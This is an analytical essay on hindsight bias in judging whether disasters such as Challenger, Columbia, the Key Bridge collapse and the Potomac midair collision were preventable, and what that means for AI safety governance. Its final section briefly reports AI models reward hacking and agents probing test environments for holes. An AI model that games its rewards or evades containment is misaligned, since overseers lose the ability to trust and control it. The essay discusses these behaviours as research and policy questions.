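The commission's table lists blow-by in the field joints on only two flights, 51-C at 53°F and 61-A at 75°F. A chart of blow-by, which concerned the engineers most, would have had one point at the cold end and another among the warmer flights, and it would have helped Mulloy's case. Boisjoly had seen much more soot on 51-C, but he had only two cases and no agreed scale for measuring the soot.

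Tufte is right that comparing all the flights would have strengthened the engineers' case, and the commission also blamed NASA and Thiokol for never doing so. But his chart depends on the right cause and the right measure of damage, which were easier to choose after the accident. Even without that comparison, the engineers had a good reason to stop the launch, because the O-ring rubber had failed to spring back at 50°F and the forecast was much colder.

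### How many other parts had waivers

The field joint was one of many parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle. Official totals for January 1986 are hard to find. According to Space.com's *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, in 2003 the newspaper *Florida Today* counted 1,672 waivers for such parts at the time of *Columbia*'s launch. That was twice as many as at *Challenger*'s launch, which implies about 840 in 1986. The Columbia board counted 4,222 items rated Criticality 1 or 1R, of which 3,233 had waivers. The newspaper presumably counted a narrower class.

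A waiver in 1986 was a very weak warning because NASA rated failures by their worst possible effect, regardless of how likely they were. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) describes this practice and reports that engineers used the paperwork to justify keeping a design and made little effort to eliminate the ways it could fail. Like a manager with 1,000 open safety concerns, an official reading the resulting list could not tell which items needed attention first.

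Other evidence did set the booster joints apart, since few of those 840 parts can have been burning on flight after flight. The evidence from flight 51-B was even stronger, because it contradicted the calculation NASA had relied on to accept erosion. The O-ring in the nozzle joint had lost 2.4 times the predicted maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, argued to Mulloy that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joint too. Anyone at Marshall could have calculated in July 1985 that the same overshoot in a field joint would remove about 0.22 inches of O-ring, far more than the 0.125 inches that tests had shown to be tolerable.

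By the evening of January 27 the warning was unmistakable. The Columbia board describes reconsidering a launch the night before as unprecedented. In 24 previous launches, managers had apparently never received a last-minute recommendation from Thiokol against launching, so they had no earlier false alarms to make them discount this one.

### Whether waiting would have worked

Thiokol first suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. Its later limit of 53°F might have meant a longer wait, though probably not until April. NASA had flown with O-rings at 58°F 16 days earlier. The limit matched the coldest earlier flight, so it would not have delayed any of those flights on the day it flew.

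According to the estimates by Dalal and the other two statisticians, waiting for 60°F would have lowered the chance of disaster by 11 percentage points. Under the Hand formula, that reduction justifies any delay costing less than about a ninth of the value of the shuttle and its crew. Nobody had these estimates on January 27. But even an official who thought the cold added only 1 percentage point of risk should have accepted a delay costing less than a hundredth of that value, and a wait of a few days surely would have cost less than that.

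Warmer weather would not have cured everything. The House Committee on Science and Technology, in a chapter called *Casing Joint Design* in its 1986 report, thought that several faults had acted together:

- At the spot where the joint leaked, the gap between the metal parts was about 0.004 inches, when the O-ring needed about 0.020 to move into place promptly.
- The cold had stiffened the rubber. Thiokol later calculated that this joint had been at only 16°F.
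- Seven inches of rain had fallen on the shuttle while it stood on the pad, and water freezing in the joint could have pushed the second O-ring out of position.
- Burned material probably plugged the leak within three seconds of ignition. Strong gusts and rising engine thrust may have shaken it loose about a minute into the flight.

Waiting would have softened the rubber and melted any ice, but it would not have changed the gap. If the risk was 13 percent in the cold and 2 percent at 60°F, there is roughly an 85 percent chance that launching on a warmer day would have prevented the accident. The uncertainty is considerable, but it does not justify the decision to launch.

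Launching in warmer weather would still have left the next crew in danger. If every flight carried a 2 percent risk of losing the shuttle, NASA would have had about a 38 percent chance of losing at least one in 24 launches. Redesigning the joint would have addressed this risk, and engineers had asked for a redesign since 1977. But in August 1985 Thiokol had only preliminary concepts, including 43 for the field joints, and Thompson expected some of the long-term solutions to take several years. NASA could have stopped flying until a solution was ready, but that would have cost much more than a few days' delay.

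### Columbia

On January 16, 2003, a piece of foam insulation broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank and struck the left wing 81.9 seconds into the flight. When the shuttle returned to the atmosphere on February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing and destroyed the vehicle, killing another crew of seven.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called both accidents "failures of foresight". In each case engineers judged a problem tolerable when it first appeared, although the design did not allow for it. They then counted every safe return as evidence that the next flight would be safe. On *Columbia*'s last flight, foam came off the left bipod ramp of the tank, as it had on about 10 percent of the flights for which there was visible evidence. In October 2002 a large piece had hit one of the boosters on an earlier flight. Managers gave the problem a lower status than earlier cases had received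 and postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after *Columbia*'s flight.

The board tried to avoid hindsight. It rejected a comparison to Russian roulette made by Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, because a person who plays Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent, and NASA's managers did not. It also wrote that the importance of the foam and the O-rings "became clear only in retrospect". That seems to undercut the charge of poor foresight, because it is hard to say what the managers failed to foresee if nobody could have seen the danger.

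The charge against NASA makes more sense as a failure to find out whether the foam was dangerous. Before the accident, NASA had not tested what would happen if foam from the ramp hit the front edge of a wing, and its record of harmless strikes was no substitute for a test. *Columbia* was on the 113th shuttle flight, so at a rate of 10 percent, the ramp had lost foam on at most about 11 earlier flights. With no disasters in 11 cases, Laplace's rule of succession still gives a 1 in 13 chance of disaster in the next. This figure is crude and ignores the engineers' reasons for thinking that light foam was harmless, but it is high enough to have made a test worthwhile.

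The board's agreement with Vaughan is not independent support for her theory, because she wrote most of the chapter that compares the accidents, according to *NASA Cultures*. The chapter does report an important difference, which is that the board found no series of worried memos about foam like the one about O-rings. NASA had treated damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles as routine maintenance since before the first flight. Days after the accident, the shuttle program's manager held up a piece of foam and said he doubted that it could have been the cause. His doubt, even after the accident, is good evidence that he had not considered foam dangerous before it.

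Some engineers worried when they saw film of the strike the day after *Columbia*'s launch, and they asked for Defense Department pictures of the wing. Managers canceled the first request because it had not gone through the proper channels. They then told the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for pictures, but only the pictures could have shown how bad the damage was. As in 1986, managers expected engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

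The pictures would have helped only if NASA could have acted on them. NASA engineers later studied the options at the board's request. They judged that a rescue by the shuttle *Atlantis* would have been difficult but feasible if managers had recognized the damage early and nothing had gone wrong in the preparations. They considered a repair in orbit much riskier.

### Whether repetition strengthens the claim

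The *Challenger* accident gave NASA no information about foam or wings, so it does not show that anyone knew of the particular hazard that destroyed *Columbia*. The accidents were alike in a more general way, because in both cases people had learned to live with an unexplained fault. Someone looking for such a fault after any shuttle accident would probably find one, since flights regularly had anomalies and thousands of items had waivers. Most of those accepted faults never caused a disaster. NASA also grounded the fleet for problems it considered serious, including damaged wiring and cracked parts in the fuel lines, so it had not simply stopped responding to danger.

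Repetition does strengthen the claim that NASA failed to fix known weaknesses in its safety system. In 1986 the commission criticized weak safety staffing and the failure to analyze trends. Seventeen years later the board found that NASA still had no systematic way to identify trends and had again cut its safety staff to save money. NASA knew about these weaknesses and had a remedy, so leaving them in place was an adoption failure. It is less certain that correcting them would have saved *Columbia*. Even with a better system, NASA would have had to notice the foam losses, question the belief that they were harmless, pay for a test of the wing, and then ground the shuttle.

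### Verdicts

| | *Challenger*: wait for warmer O-rings | *Challenger*: fix the joint first | *Columbia*: fix the foam first | *Columbia*: photograph the wing in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone knew of the hazard | Yes, though not those with the final say | Yes, from 1977 | Mostly as a maintenance problem | Yes, several groups of engineers |
| The warning stood out | Yes | Yes, by July 1985 | Doubtful | Yes |
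| A working remedy existed | Yes | Untested designs, or a halt to flights | A halt to flights | Pictures yes, rescue uncertain |
| It was worth the cost | Clearly | Probably, by August 1985 | Unclear for a halt, yes for a wing test | Clearly |
| It would have stopped the accident | Very likely | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Perhaps |

Halting flights would prevent any launch accident, so the last row is little help in judging the two middle columns, where the claim depends on whether the evidence at the time justified such an expensive step. For *Challenger*, it probably did once flight 51-B had disproved the erosion calculation. For *Columbia*, NASA first needed to learn what foam could do to a wing, which a fairly simple test could have shown.

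The claim that NASA should have delayed *Challenger* passes all five parts. The temperature data look clearer in hindsight than they were, but on January 27 the engineers had a plausible mechanism, a test that supported it and a remedy with very minor drawbacks.

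## Checking a claim against what was recorded beforehand

The best evidence about *Challenger* came from memos and charts written before the launch. An inquiry can look for records like these, or it can try to get its members to judge as if they did not know the outcome. Psychologists have mostly studied the second approach, which has had modest success.

### Correcting the judge

Kamin and Rachlinski list experiments in which researchers failed to reduce hindsight bias by urging people to try harder, making the task more relevant to them, rewarding unbiased answers or telling them about the bias. Thirty years later, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* reports that warnings have no discernible effect.

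Making people explain how events could have gone otherwise reduces hindsight bias somewhat. In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff described scientific experiments to volunteers and asked how likely a given result was to recur if the experiment was repeated. Volunteers who were told that the result had occurred thought it more likely to recur than volunteers who only had to imagine it. The difference shrank when volunteers also had to consider how they would have explained the opposite result. In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a patient's history and three possible diagnoses. Those who knew the correct diagnosis were less likely to show hindsight bias if they had to write a reason for each of the three.

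An accident board could similarly use the same file to write the strongest case that the plane would land safely. Putting the case in writing may matter, since a judge's spoken request to imagine other endings made no visible difference in the drawbridge trial. Kamin and Rachlinski conclude that such exercises reduce the bias but that no known technique removes it.

A recent experiment got a better result from a plain instruction. Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, tested 52 first-year psychology students and 49 psychologists and psychiatrists who worked with offenders. All of them read half a page about a young man who had served a prison sentence for murdering his mother, and rated from 0 to 100 the risk, as of his release, that he would offend again. Some learned nothing more. Others learned that he had gone on to commit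 a violent offense, and some of these also got an instruction to disregard it, because nobody could have known it at the time. The average ratings were:

| | Not told of the offense | Told | Told to disregard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 78 | 64 |
| Professionals | 45 | 50 | 45 |

Among the students, the instruction removed about two-thirds of the rise. Weber and colleagues think it worked because it was specific to the task and came just as people gave their ratings. But Fischhoff gave a similar instruction in 1975 and it barely helped. A student who reads that a fact should not count can also just move the slider down, without coming to see the case as someone who didn't know the outcome would.

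The professionals showed no significant bias, but with only 14 people in one group and 22 in the other, this result does not rule one out. Their estimated rise was 5 points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly −10 to 20, so the true effect could be zero or nearly as large as the students'. Weber and colleagues suggest that training protected the professionals, 85 percent of whom said they knew about cognitive biases in forensic work, compared with 37 percent of the students. But warnings did not work in the earlier experiments, so knowing about a bias is not enough to prevent it.

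Training people to resist cognitive biases in general has a small effect. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomized trials among students, with 10,941 participants. The average benefit in the 41 studies they could pool was g = 0.26 (a measure much like d), with a 95 percent interval of 0.14 to 0.39. If scores follow a bell curve, about 60 percent of trained students would do better than the average untrained one. All the trials had an unclear or high risk of bias in their methods, and nobody knows how well the benefit carries over to decisions outside the classroom. The trials also covered many biases besides hindsight, so an accident board should not assume a training course has dealt with hindsight bias.

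### Keeping the outcome from the judge

Reviewers who do not know the outcome cannot be swayed by it. In a blind review, an organizer gives them the file as it stood on the day of the decision. Reviewers who received only that file could guess the outcome, because people seldom order a review of a decision that went well, so the organizer has to mix it with files on comparable decisions that ended harmlessly.

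Suppose a safety office mixes the concern that preceded a fatal accident with 19 others from the same year, and asks ten engineers from elsewhere to mark the five most urgent. An engineer who chose at random would have a 25 percent chance of including that concern. If eight of the ten include it, competent people could evidently tell that the warning was serious, since random choices would lead eight or more to include it only about once in 2,400 tries. If only two or three include it, the charge that managers overlooked an obvious danger is doubtful.

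The file can still mislead blind reviewers. If investigators assembled it after the accident, it probably contains more pages about the concern that proved fatal than about the others. Hiding the outcome also does not remove people's general preference for precautions. Blind review is impossible for disasters that every engineer has heard of, and the nearest substitute is an audit that someone happened to carry out before the accident.

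Courts could hide the outcome from jurors by splitting a trial. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a 1989 proposal by Wexler and Schopp for cases in which a released psychiatric patient becomes violent and the victim sues the doctor. Jurors would first decide whether the release was careless, given what the doctor knew at the time, and would hear about the violence only afterward. Kamin and Rachlinski think this may be the only way to remove the bias completely, but they doubt that a court could keep jurors ignorant of the outcome, since people do not sue over releases that go well. As of 1995, splitting a trial for this purpose was unprecedented.

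Courts often try liability separately from damages, and there is some evidence that juries then find less liability. But jurors in such a trial still know that an accident happened, and lack only the details of the damage it caused. In the railroad experiment, only knowing about the accident itself affected people's judgments, so the usual way of splitting a trial may withhold the less biasing of the two facts.

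It is easier to get an unbiased ruling before the outcome exists than to hide the outcome afterward. Kamin and Rachlinski describe an experiment by Casper and colleagues (1989) about a man suing the police over an illegal search. Participants sympathized with him more if the officers had found nothing than if they had found damning evidence, although the legality of a search does not depend on what it turns up. A judge ruling on a search warrant decides before anyone knows what the police will find. A committee that rejects a precaution and writes down why is in much the same position, and investigators can read its minutes years later.

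### Records from before the event

A dated warning shows who knew of a hazard, when they knew, and what they wanted done, but it does not prove they were right to worry, since some people warn about almost any hazard.

A dated estimate of the risk is more useful because a reviewer can put it into the Hand formula. One accident does not refute the estimate, since an event with a 1 percent risk should happen one time in a hundred. But if an office has rated 200 risks at 1 percent and 15 of those events have happened, instead of about two, its estimates are too low. A reviewer can then fairly disregard its estimate for the fatal accident.

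To judge how much the warning before a disaster stood out, a reviewer has to collect all comparable warnings, and should define "comparable" before finding out which of them came true. A complaint that looks exceptional among those about one helicopter route may look ordinary among all the complaints a control tower files in a year. A full count shows how often such warnings come true, but not whether acting on them was worthwhile.

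If most similar organizations had the same information and took the precaution, it was probably workable and affordable. If hardly any did, the organization that had the accident was no more careless than the rest, but all of them may have been careless.

Cost estimates made before the disaster are valuable because almost any precaution looks cheap next to a disaster. An old budget request shows what officials thought they would be giving up. But people who dislike a proposal may exaggerate its price, so the amount another organization actually paid for the precaution is better evidence.

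None of these records can establish the last of the five parts of a preventability claim, that the precaution would have stopped this accident. Engineers have to work that out afterward with tests and simulations, and here knowing how the accident unfolded helps them.

Missing records are harder to interpret. An empty file may mean that nothing happened or that nobody looked. If pilots report half of their close calls, a year with ten close calls has only about a one in a thousand chance of producing no reports. But every year will look safe if pilots never report anything, however many close calls they have.

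When a reporting system has no record of a hazard, checking whether it recorded anything else can help show whether the hazard was absent or just unreported. The Army brigade whose helicopter collided with a jet over the Potomac had no reports of near midair collisions in the area. But NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy testified that the brigade's pilots had not submitted a hazard report for any reason in the year before the accident, so the lack of near-collision reports is not evidence that none occurred.

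### The Key Bridge

On March 26, 2024, the containership *Dali* lost power while leaving Baltimore and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Much of the bridge fell into the river, killing six highway workers. The NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) reported that the bridge's owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority (MDTA), had never done a calculation that would have revealed the danger.

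The method had been available since 1991. After a ship hit the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida in 1980, the NTSB had asked for standards on protecting bridge piers. The national association of state highway officials, AASHTO, eventually published a guide that included this formula:

AF = N × PA × PG × PC × PF

AF is the annual frequency of collapse, which nearly equals the yearly probability of collapse when it is small. N is the number of ships that could hit the pier in a year, PA the probability that a ship goes off course, PG the probability that an off-course ship hits the pier, and PC the probability that the bridge then collapses. PF adjusts for anything that shields the pier, such as land or a "dolphin", a separate structure in the water that can stop or deflect a ship. Engineers calculate AF for each pier and type of ship and add up the results.

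For the Key Bridge, the NTSB calculated an annual risk of 0.002921, or about 1 in 342. Nearly all of this risk came from the two piers beside the shipping channel, one of which the *Dali* hit. AASHTO's limit for a bridge of this importance is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The Key Bridge's risk was almost 30 times that limit and nearly three times the looser limit for less important bridges.

The NTSB did this calculation after the collapse, but there was little room for hindsight to affect the result. AASHTO had set the formula and the limits years before, and many of the inputs are measurements, such as water depth and ship traffic. Others require judgment, but the combined error would have to inflate the result almost thirtyfold for the bridge to have been within its limit.

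Nobody could have learned this from the bridge's record. Ocean-going ships passed between the two main piers 3,775 times in 2023, so the estimate equals roughly one collapse in 1.3 million passages. If the bridge had carried the same risk in each of its 47 years, it would still have had about an 87 percent chance of surviving them all.

The record did include one near miss, in 1980, when a containership called the *Blue Nagoya* lost its steering and hit the same pier. The pier's fender stopped the ship but was destroyed, and the replacement followed the original design. The collision had shown that ships could lose control there, but also that the fender worked against a ship about a tenth the weight of the *Dali*. Reusing the design seems careless now that a much heavier ship has hit the pier.

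Ships later grew much larger, especially after the Panama Canal was expanded in 2016. The NTSB used recent traffic data, so its result does not show when the risk first passed the limit. The case against the MDTA is therefore stronger for its last few years of inaction than for 1991.

Maryland's officials almost certainly knew about the method. According to the NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the state's highway administration was on the committee that developed the guide's 2009 edition, and the MDTA was on a subcommittee for design specifications that refer to the guide. The guide recommended the calculation for older bridges like this one, but neither AASHTO nor the Federal Highway Administration could require it.

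Most other owners had not assessed their bridges recently either. The NTSB looked for bridges built before 1996 with piers in the water, at least 80 feet of clearance and at least 100 passages a year by ocean-going ships. It found 72, and only 4 had a recent assessment. The other 68 belonged to 30 owners.

So the MDTA was no more careless than most bridge owners. The other owners had no current result to consider, so their inaction does not show that the calculation was a waste of effort. By November 2025 all of them had answered the NTSB's request to do the calculation, and 20 either had a bridge above the limit or had not finished. If all 68 bridges were as vulnerable as the Key Bridge, ships would bring one down about every five years. Such collapses have been much rarer, so most of the others are probably safer.

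The MDTA's own files were of little use for checking the claim. Insurance Journal's *Maryland Could Have Reduced Risk of Key Bridge Collapse* (2025) reports Homendy's statement that the authority could not supply the data for an assessment based on current traffic, so the NTSB had to develop the data itself. An official could truthfully have said in 2023 that no study had found the bridge above the limit, but only because the MDTA had not done the study. The MDTA said an evaluation was already under way when the NTSB asked for its results in the fall of 2024. It blamed the disaster solely on the ship and the companies that owned and operated it.

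A calculation alone would not have saved lives. The MDTA would also have had to choose a form of protection, pay for it and finish building it before March 2024, and that protection would have had to stop a ship as large as the *Dali*. The bridge already had four dolphins, each 28 feet across, and the *Dali* touched none of them. The NTSB gives a loose wire on the ship as the probable cause of the collision. It lists the lack of protection as contributing to the collapse, but says only that an assessment "could have" led to such protection.

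There is some evidence that owners act on such results. The owners of all four bridges with recent assessments were reducing the vulnerability or planned to soon. But four is a small number, and the collapse in Baltimore may have prompted the owners to act.

The Hand formula gives a rough idea of what protection would have been worth. The NTSB puts the cost of replacing the bridge at $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion. Reducing the yearly risk to AASHTO's limit would have avoided an expected loss of about $12 million to $15 million a year, leaving aside deaths and traffic delays. At an interest rate of 4 percent, that would justify spending roughly $300 million up front. But the replacement cost was estimated after the collapse, and an official in 2019 would probably have used a lower figure. The calculation would still have been well worth doing, because nobody could sensibly decide about protection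 without it.

The *Dali*'s two blackouts in port the day before the collision were also less important as a warning than they seem in hindsight. The NTSB found that the ship's ability to get under way after them was not a factor. The loose wire caused the first blackout of the voyage, which left the ship without propulsion or steering. The second had the same cause as one of the blackouts in port, a fuel pump that could not restart by itself, but by then the ship was already in trouble.

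A narrower claim is that the highway workers could have been saved. The ship's pilots raised the alarm, and police had cleared the bridge of traffic about 48 seconds before the impact, but nobody warned the workers. The NTSB thinks they may have had time to drive to a section that stayed up. Warning them would have required only a quick way to reach them, not new piers or an estimate of the risk. The main doubt is whether there was enough time.

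The MDTA's failure to do the calculation was clearly an adoption failure. It is much less certain that doing it would have saved the bridge, because that depends on a design, a price and a construction schedule that nobody had drawn up.

### The midair collision near Washington

For the Key Bridge there was a risk limit but little in the way of warnings. Around Reagan National Airport there were plenty of warnings, but no agreed limit to compare them with. Homendy's testimony gives counts from several systems, some of which run past the collision in January 2025:

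| Record | Period | Number | Use before the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | The airline reviewed its own pilots' reports |
| Automatic commands to airline pilots to avoid other aircraft | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month | Nobody actively monitored the ground-based data |
| Helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 within 1,000 feet of an airplane | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 | The FAA did not track it |
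| The same, within 500 feet | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 | The FAA did not track it |
| Automated FAA reports of possible safety risks | June 2022 to May 2025 | 874 | FAA reviewers classified none as a near midair collision |

The last row shows how a record can be reassuring because nobody looked for the danger. Those 874 reports listed no near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls over the same period. The reviewers had concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule. Often nobody had, because a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft may take over responsibility for avoiding it, and then no minimum distance applies.

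That rule also makes the counts harder to interpret, because some of the 348 encounters within 500 feet may have involved pilots who could see each other and were in full control. Analysts also produced several of these figures after the collision, when they knew where to look. An official who had asked for the radar data in 2023 would have seen a cluster of encounters near the future accident site, but also clusters north and south of the airport, on the approaches to other runways, and could not have singled out Route 4 and runway 33 from the map alone.

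After the near collision of 2013, the tower's controllers asked the FAA to move the route. They also used safety reports to identify hotspots, including one where the aircraft later collided, and asked the FAA to mark them on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, explaining that the term "hotspot" applied to movements on the ground and that such markings were outside the chart's specification. This record is useful because it preserves the agency's reasoning from before the accident, which was about charting conventions. In July 2015, someone also reported a near miss between a helicopter and an airplane circling to land on runway 33, the same maneuver the jet was making in 2025.

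Inspectors from outside the tower provided something close to a blind review. They had seen helicopters fly near arriving airplanes without the controller warning either aircraft. In November 2024, two months before the collision, they also noted "a few occurrences" of a controller telling arriving pilots that a helicopter had them in sight before the helicopter's crew had said so. After the collision, the NTSB saw such findings as symptoms of a workforce under constant pressure to "make it work". The difference between the two assessments suggests that the danger was less obvious in 2024 than it looks now. But one inspector did talk to the tower's manager about possible conflicts with the helicopter routes.

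Only the FAA had access to most of this information. The Army did not ask for the FAA's data, and the airline could not see the radar-based counts. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its flights were triggering avoidance commands in airliners.

Some of the NTSB's earlier recommendations are less relevant to the accident than they seem. After two air-tour planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to require tour operators in busy areas to have traffic alerts using ADS-B In. In October 2023 it criticized the lack of such a requirement for small commercial passenger operators. The FAA replied in November 2024 that its existing rules were adequate. These proposals did not cover scheduled airliners or Army helicopters, so accepting them would not have put the equipment in either aircraft, even though the FAA's reply looks terrible two months before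 a collision. The NTSB's broader case for ADS-B In is more relevant.

The FAA's own orders also required a yearly review of helicopter route charts, but the agency could not produce any documents showing that it had reviewed the Washington chart. The NTSB concludes that these reviews would have been an opportunity to notice how close Route 4 was to the approach to runway 33. That is reasonable, but the reviews were meant to check whether a chart was accurate and still useful, and a conscientious reviewer might have approved the route again.

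The weakest part of the case is still how much of a burden moving the route would have been. If the FAA ever estimated this, the controllers who proposed the change did not hear the result. The FAA quickly removed the stretch after the crash, but that does not show that the burden was small. Homendy testified in February 2026 that the NTSB's request for an alternative route was still open.

Even so, the claim against the FAA over Route 4 is strong. The people who knew the airspace best had identified the location and the remedy years earlier, the agency had data that supported them, and the only recorded reason for a refusal did not address the risk. The same claim against the Army is weaker because its commanders did not have those warnings, though they can fairly be criticized for having no working system to collect them.

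The records are much less help in judging another precaution, assigning helicopters and airplanes to separate controllers. On the night of the collision, one controller was handling both, although the tower had enough staff to separate the jobs. The NTSB includes the resulting workload among the causes. To judge the supervisor's decision fairly, investigators would need to know how often supervisors had combined the jobs in similar traffic without trouble, but in 2023 the tower had dropped its requirement to log when and why they did so.

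## How the bias changes the lessons drawn for AI

Writers on AI safety often argue that because people usually knew how to prevent older disasters and failed to do it, the danger from AI is mainly a problem of will and governance, and less one of missing technical knowledge. Hindsight bias can lead them to overestimate how many of those disasters people knew how to prevent, just as it can distort judgments about a single accident. Such an error would matter because better enforcement cannot supply precautions that nobody has yet.

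### Lessons from reactors, rockets and airliners

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) state the premise most plainly in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They reject the idea that disasters such as Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima, the Bhopal chemical leak and the loss of *Challenger* are freak accidents. They write that, on closer examination, "the risks and hazards were well-known beforehand but not acted upon", for social, political and economic reasons. They think AI is less novel than many safety researchers assume, and want its developers to follow other high-risk industries in managing organizations as carefully as machines. Their suggestions include senior safety staff, rewards for employees who raise awkward objections, and records of who was responsible for what.

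The same paper also warns against the simple version of this argument. It says that blaming accidents on missing precautions "oversimplifies safety", because many accidents happen when every part works as intended, and designers would probably have prevented such a failure if they had foreseen it. These accidents were hardly well known beforehand, though people may have known of the separate hazards but not how they would combine, which would be a knowledge gap.

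One of the paper's AI examples is just as hard to classify. A health care model used patients' past costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States had lower costs for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but had not seen that using costs would cause it. Kroll and colleagues classify the case as poor risk perception, but it was at least partly a knowledge gap, which the developers could have closed by looking at the data.

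Others start from nuclear power alone. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares reactor meltdowns with a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. After describing how governance shaped the nuclear industry's handling of risk, it says that "the lesson for AI governance is clear" and that rules should encourage companies to engage with emerging risks instead of just following set procedures. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey, finds that researchers who borrow from the regulation of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance are "quite optimistic" that AI rules can build on proven frameworks.

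*Beyond Training* (2026) is more cautious. It considers finance, medicines and aviation, and concludes that none is a complete template for AI. It argues that aviation offers the most useful lessons on incident reporting, including keeping reports separate from legal liability. This recommendation doesn't depend on how many past accidents were failures to adopt known precautions, because industries also discover unknown hazards through reporting.

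### The view that the precautions do not exist

The FAA could have closed a helicopter route and known that this would keep helicopters off it. People who see AI risk as a technical problem doubt that developers have any precaution as dependable. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes how opinions of Anthropic, a leading developer, divide on this question. One of his section headings reads "The Technical Problems of AI Safety Are Not Solved". He thinks Anthropic can probably provide what the field needs if that is mainly "operational excellence" and people who care about safety. If the problems go well beyond that, he writes, "things look rather grim for everyone".

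Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which independently assesses the risks of advanced AI. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing the environments where companies test AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. She says companies can strengthen these environments, but "your agents are going to be much more capable in six months", and they will look for new holes if they still have the same motives. She wants companies, researchers and governments to develop a new science of training models that are not motivated to cheat. She also wants uniformly enforced rules.

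People can also make the opposite mistake. Someone who finds the technical problems fascinating may overlook a dull precaution that would work, such as stopping a test when it goes wrong.

### Fourteen verdicts, ten failures

Suppose reviewers examine 20 disasters, of which 10 were adoption failures, where people ignored a known precaution, and 10 were knowledge gaps, where the hazard was still unknown. The reviewers correctly identify 9 of the adoption failures. Because hindsight makes unknown hazards look obvious, they also misclassify 5 of the knowledge gaps as adoption failures. A writer who accepts these verdicts will report that 14 of the 20 disasters, or 70 percent, were adoption failures, when the true share was 50 percent.

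If s is the true share of adoption failures, then

share of "ignored" verdicts = 0.9s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.5 + 0.4s

With these error rates, the reviewers would reach about 10 such verdicts even if none of the 20 disasters was an adoption failure, and about 18 if all of them were. The correction depends heavily on how often they misjudge knowledge gaps:

| Knowledge gaps that reviewers misjudge | True adoption failures that fit 14 verdicts in 20 |
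|---|---|
| 10% | 15 |
| 30% | About 13 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 70% | 0 |

The rates in this example are invented, and the experiments on hindsight do not supply real ones. The drawbridge study showed that jurors were more willing than planners to require a precaution, but nobody knows which group was right about the bridge. To measure how often accident boards mistake knowledge gaps for adoption failures, researchers would need a set of disasters already classified from records made before the disasters happened. A board that works from such records may have an error rate near 10 percent, in which case its count would need little correction. In the top row, the true number is slightly higher than 14, because the board misses some real adoption failures.

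Twenty disasters is also a small sample. With 10 of each kind and the original error rates, the number of "ignored" verdicts would fall between 12 and 16 about five times in six. Someone who knew the error rates exactly and corrected for them would estimate 5 adoption failures if there were 12 such verdicts, and 15 if there were 16.

In this example, the reviewers are right more often when they reach their less common verdict, that nobody had a usable precaution. They reach it for 6 disasters, and 5 of those (83 percent) really were knowledge gaps. They blame 14 disasters on an ignored precaution, and 9 of those (64 percent) really were adoption failures.

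### Hazards that never reach the list

Even if reviewers classified every disaster correctly, a list of disasters would be a poor guide to how people treat hazards, because when people know about a hazard and control it, there is no accident and usually no inquiry. Like most people who write about such lessons, Kroll and colleagues chose their main cases because the cases were disasters.

Suppose a mature industry has 1,100 hazards. People know remedies for 1,000 of them and use 900 of those remedies, which leaves 100 hazards with an unused remedy and 100 with no known remedy. If one in ten hazards in each group leads to a disaster, 10 disasters will come from unused remedies and 10 from missing ones, the same mix as before. Someone reading a list of these disasters might think that people in the industry fail to use known remedies about half the time, but they use them 90 percent of the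 time.

Now suppose that people in a new industry are equally conscientious but know remedies for only half of their hazards:

| | Mature industry | New industry |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards with a known remedy | 1,000 | 550 |
| Of these, remedy not used | 100 | 55 |
| Hazards with no known remedy | 100 | 550 |
| Disasters | 20 | About 60 |
| Share that were adoption failures | 50% | About 9% |

People in the two industries are equally willing to take precautions, but their disaster histories look very different. The share of disasters that come from failures to adopt known precautions depends on how much an industry knows as well as how well it uses that knowledge. Even a perfect count from aviation or nuclear power is therefore a poor guide to AI unless we also know how many of AI's hazards have working remedies, and the two sides disagree about that.

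AI developers have successes that a history of disasters would leave out. One known hazard is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as its developers intended. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that it had patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it had observed. A list of accidents would include only some of the hacks it missed.

Kroll and colleagues say that the preconditions of disaster, such as constant rush and a culture of "no bad news", are common in the information technology sector. If so, most organizations with these traits have not had a disaster, and finding the traits after one does not show that they caused it. To show that they did, an investigator would also have to know how often disasters happen in organizations without them.

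### What a corrected count still supports

Ten adoption failures in 20 disasters would still be many. They may also cost less to prevent than the other ten, because the remedies already exist. A government with a small budget could accept the full correction for hindsight bias and still sensibly begin by enforcing known precautions.

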